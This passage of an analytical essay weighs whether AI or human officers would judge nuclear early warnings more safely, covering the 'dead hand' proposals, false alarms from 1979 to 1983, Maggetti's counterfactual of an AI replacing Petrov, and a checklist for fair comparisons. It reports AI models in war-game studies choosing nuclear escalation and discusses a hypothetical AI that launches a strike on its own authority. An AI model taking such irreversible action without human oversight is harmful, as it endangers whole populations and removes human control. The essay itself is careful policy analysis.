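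*The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) makes a more recent version of the comparison, using real AI results. It contrasts Petrov with the three models in Payne's games and argues that he observed the nuclear taboo because he was human and afraid. But their roles differed, since Petrov had no weapons and the models played heads of state. Ordinary people given similar choices are not reliably restrained either. Most volunteers in *The Nuclear Biscuit* retaliated, and about half of Americans in Sagan and Valentino's survey approved of bombing Iran. Nazir and Imtiaz make a better point about officers who work with AI. Petrov knew how his satellite system worked and that it could fail, but an official using an opaque model that puts the probability of a launch at 94 percent has no such knowledge.

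Payne's study had no human players, so it gave no human rate to compare with the AI models' rate. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) nevertheless calls accurate a newspaper headline about the study, which said that AI models were more willing to start a nuclear war "than human counterparts". The article's main argument, which is stronger, is that leaders will not give up the launch decision and that the realistic danger is AI's effect on the people who make it. If so, the relevant comparison is between people with AI and people without it.

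### Too little time for people

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) start from a much weaker human baseline, a president with at most six minutes to decide. They propose that the president choose responses in advance, and that an AI detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out. They fear most that a human will decide too late. Their case depends on the assumptions that new weapons are shortening the warning time and that losing the chance of a prompt response would be disastrous.

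O'Brien (2019) replies in *Whither Skynet?* that Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower over a long flight than an ordinary missile and so gives leaders more time. Cruise missiles fired from near the coast are hard to detect, but they have threatened Washington for decades. AI Frontiers argues instead that glide vehicles can maneuver around sensors and get much closer before being detected, leaving only minutes. Part of this disagreement is probably about which sensor's detection marks the start of the warning time. Satellites should see the rocket that launches a glide vehicle, but ground radars may detect the vehicle itself late. A president would then have plenty of time after the satellite report but very little after the radar report.

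O'Brien also doubts that a machine would cope better than people with the false or missing data of a real crisis. Lowther and McGiffin mention a program that mastered the board game Go, but he points out that a Go player always knows where the pieces are. O'Brien suggests cheaper ways to protect the president's ability to respond, such as mobile command posts or letters of instruction carried on submarines. Lowther and McGiffin list another alternative, a force that could absorb a first strike, though they think it has serious drawbacks. With such a force, a slow decision would do much less harm.

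In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin (2024) write that presidents do not practice deciding how to respond to a nuclear attack. They propose a peacetime session in which a new president works through attack scenarios and chooses a response to each. This is a good idea, but a president could do it without automation, so the fair baseline for their system is a president who has rehearsed.

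The 2024 version also requires several algorithms of different designs to agree before an assessment goes forward. That requirement would catch a flaw in one algorithm, but not a realistic test tape that fed the same false data to all of them. If the algorithms disagree, people step in, so they would get the hardest cases with less time to judge them. To support redundancy, Lowther and McGiffin note that none of the roughly three dozen nuclear weapons accidents since 1950 caused a nuclear detonation. That record is compatible with a detonation rate of up to 8 percent per accident, and it concerns safety devices inside bombs, not algorithms that read the same data.

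### Better sensors and data fusion

A more modest proposal is to use AI to improve warnings and leave the decision to people. According to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), AI could reduce both false warnings and missed attacks by processing large amounts of data quickly. Some supporters think that automatically combining data from more varied sensors would have stopped the famous false alarms before they frightened anyone.

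The alarm of June 3, 1980, partly supports them. The sensors contradicted the display from the start, but officers took about half an hour to end the alert. A program that compared the two could have flagged the conflict within seconds, but only if it was in the right place. Hart and Goldwater note that the faulty circuit was outside the computer that analyzed the data. An AI in that computer would have correctly found no attack, and the circuit would then have added false missiles to its report.

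In the 1983 false alarm, combining satellite and radar data would not have helped in the first few minutes, because the radars could not yet have detected any missiles. A second satellite with a different view might have helped, whether a person or a program compared the images. The best reply to the argument that AI would be safer is that it compares officers who had the sensors of their day with a machine that has better ones. If the officers had the new sensors too, only the remaining difference would be due to AI.

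### An AI at Petrov's post

Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, imagines replacing Petrov with a rule-based AI authorized to start a retaliatory strike by itself. The satellite data exceed the AI's threshold and political tension makes an attack seem more likely, so the AI begins a launch sequence. Maggetti concludes that it performs far worse than Petrov did.

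Thought experiments like this are vulnerable to hindsight bias. Johnson (2022), in *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age*, describes it as the tendency to see past events as more inevitable than they were, and argues that well-built counterfactuals can help correct it. Maggetti cites the rule that a counterfactual should change as little of history as possible, but he replaces the officer, gives the replacement the power to launch, and removes the command posts above it. He also has the AI treat even one missile as an existential threat, so it can't reason, as Petrov did, that a real attack would involve more missiles. These choices determine the result. A smaller change would be to replace Petrov with a program that reported to his superiors, could examine the raw satellite picture, and knew how large a real attack should be.

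To check whether his scenario was plausible, Maggetti asked ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether an AI would have acted as Petrov did. All three expressed doubt, which he takes as support. But their training data almost certainly included many retellings in which a wise officer overrules a faulty machine. A better check would be to give the models disguised warning data and examine their assessments.

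In a companion scenario set at Chernobyl in 1986, Maggetti imagines operators ignoring an AI that correctly warns of disaster. He concludes that final authority should go to whichever side is better placed to prevent the worse error, which means people for nuclear warnings and automatic shutdown systems for reactors. Giving people the final say on nuclear warnings assumes that a wrong launch is worse than a missed attack, which Lowther and McGiffin might dispute. Even if a good AI could have matched Petrov, Maggetti's practical advice is sound. He recommends requiring confirmation from an independent source, making the AI display its uncertainty, and guaranteeing people time to think.

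### Comparisons that flatter one side

| Unfair comparison | Who looks better | Example | Fairer comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test score against a worst recorded day | AI | Calm simulations against the crew of the Vincennes in a gun battle | The same cases and conditions for both |
| New software against old crews | AI | A current model against the officers of June 1980 | Current crews with current procedures |
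| Old failures removed, new ones ignored | AI | Credit for rejecting a test tape, with no test of deliberately altered data | All errors of the new arrangement |
| The best officer against the crudest machine | People | Petrov against a program that launches on any alarm | Typical officers against a design that a military might approve |
| Saves without the errors people caused | People | The catch in November 1979 without the decision to test on a live computer | The record of the whole institution |
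| Today's AI judged by 1983 software | People | A current model blamed for the Soviet satellites' mistake | The current model's own results on similar data |

The June 1980 false alarms show why the date of the human baseline matters. After false 2s appeared in the missile counts in its routine messages, NORAD removed the counts from those messages. An AI that would have caught this error therefore deserves little credit for it today.

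The same messages show how a new safeguard can create a new failure. They were sent as a routine check of the lines, but a faulty circuit turned them into reports of missiles that didn't exist. An AI that screened warnings could also create new risks, for example if an enemy learned what kind of data it reliably dismisses.

Judging machines by the 1983 computer makes them look especially bad. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Petrov said the computer reported an attack with the "highest" confidence. A modern system could express more doubt, but its developers would have to show that its confidence matched how often it was right.

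*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats Petrov's decision as an act of disobedience and asks whether military AI systems can permit such acts. Testers could measure this by recording how often officers overrule the AI when it is wrong. They should also record how often officers overrule it when it is right, so that the results include harmful disobedience as well as helpful disobedience.

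### What a comparison should disclose

The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues covers much of what readers need to know about the people in a test. They also ask testers without a human baseline to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and to offer another reference point. Display details are easy to leave out, and only one of the 49 papers with a human baseline that Kang and colleagues found gives the screen resolution. The political setting matters too. Wright notes that low tension in November 1979 made officers skeptical from the beginning.

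Anyone who claims that an AI would judge nuclear warnings more or less safely than people should state:

- which decision each side made, and what authority came with it
- who the people were, how the testers chose them, and whether the score is for an average officer, the best one or a whole crew
- what information, time, displays and outside sources each side had, and how tense the political situation was
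- how many warnings each side judged, how many were hard, and how many were truly independent of one another
- both error rates, with their uncertainty, and the number of true attacks in the test
- the assumed chance of a real attack, and the harm assigned to each error
- which faults could mislead every copy of the AI or every member of the crew, and which failures the AI could introduce
- the version of the AI and the date of the human procedures
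- how crews perform with the AI and without it, or that nobody has measured this
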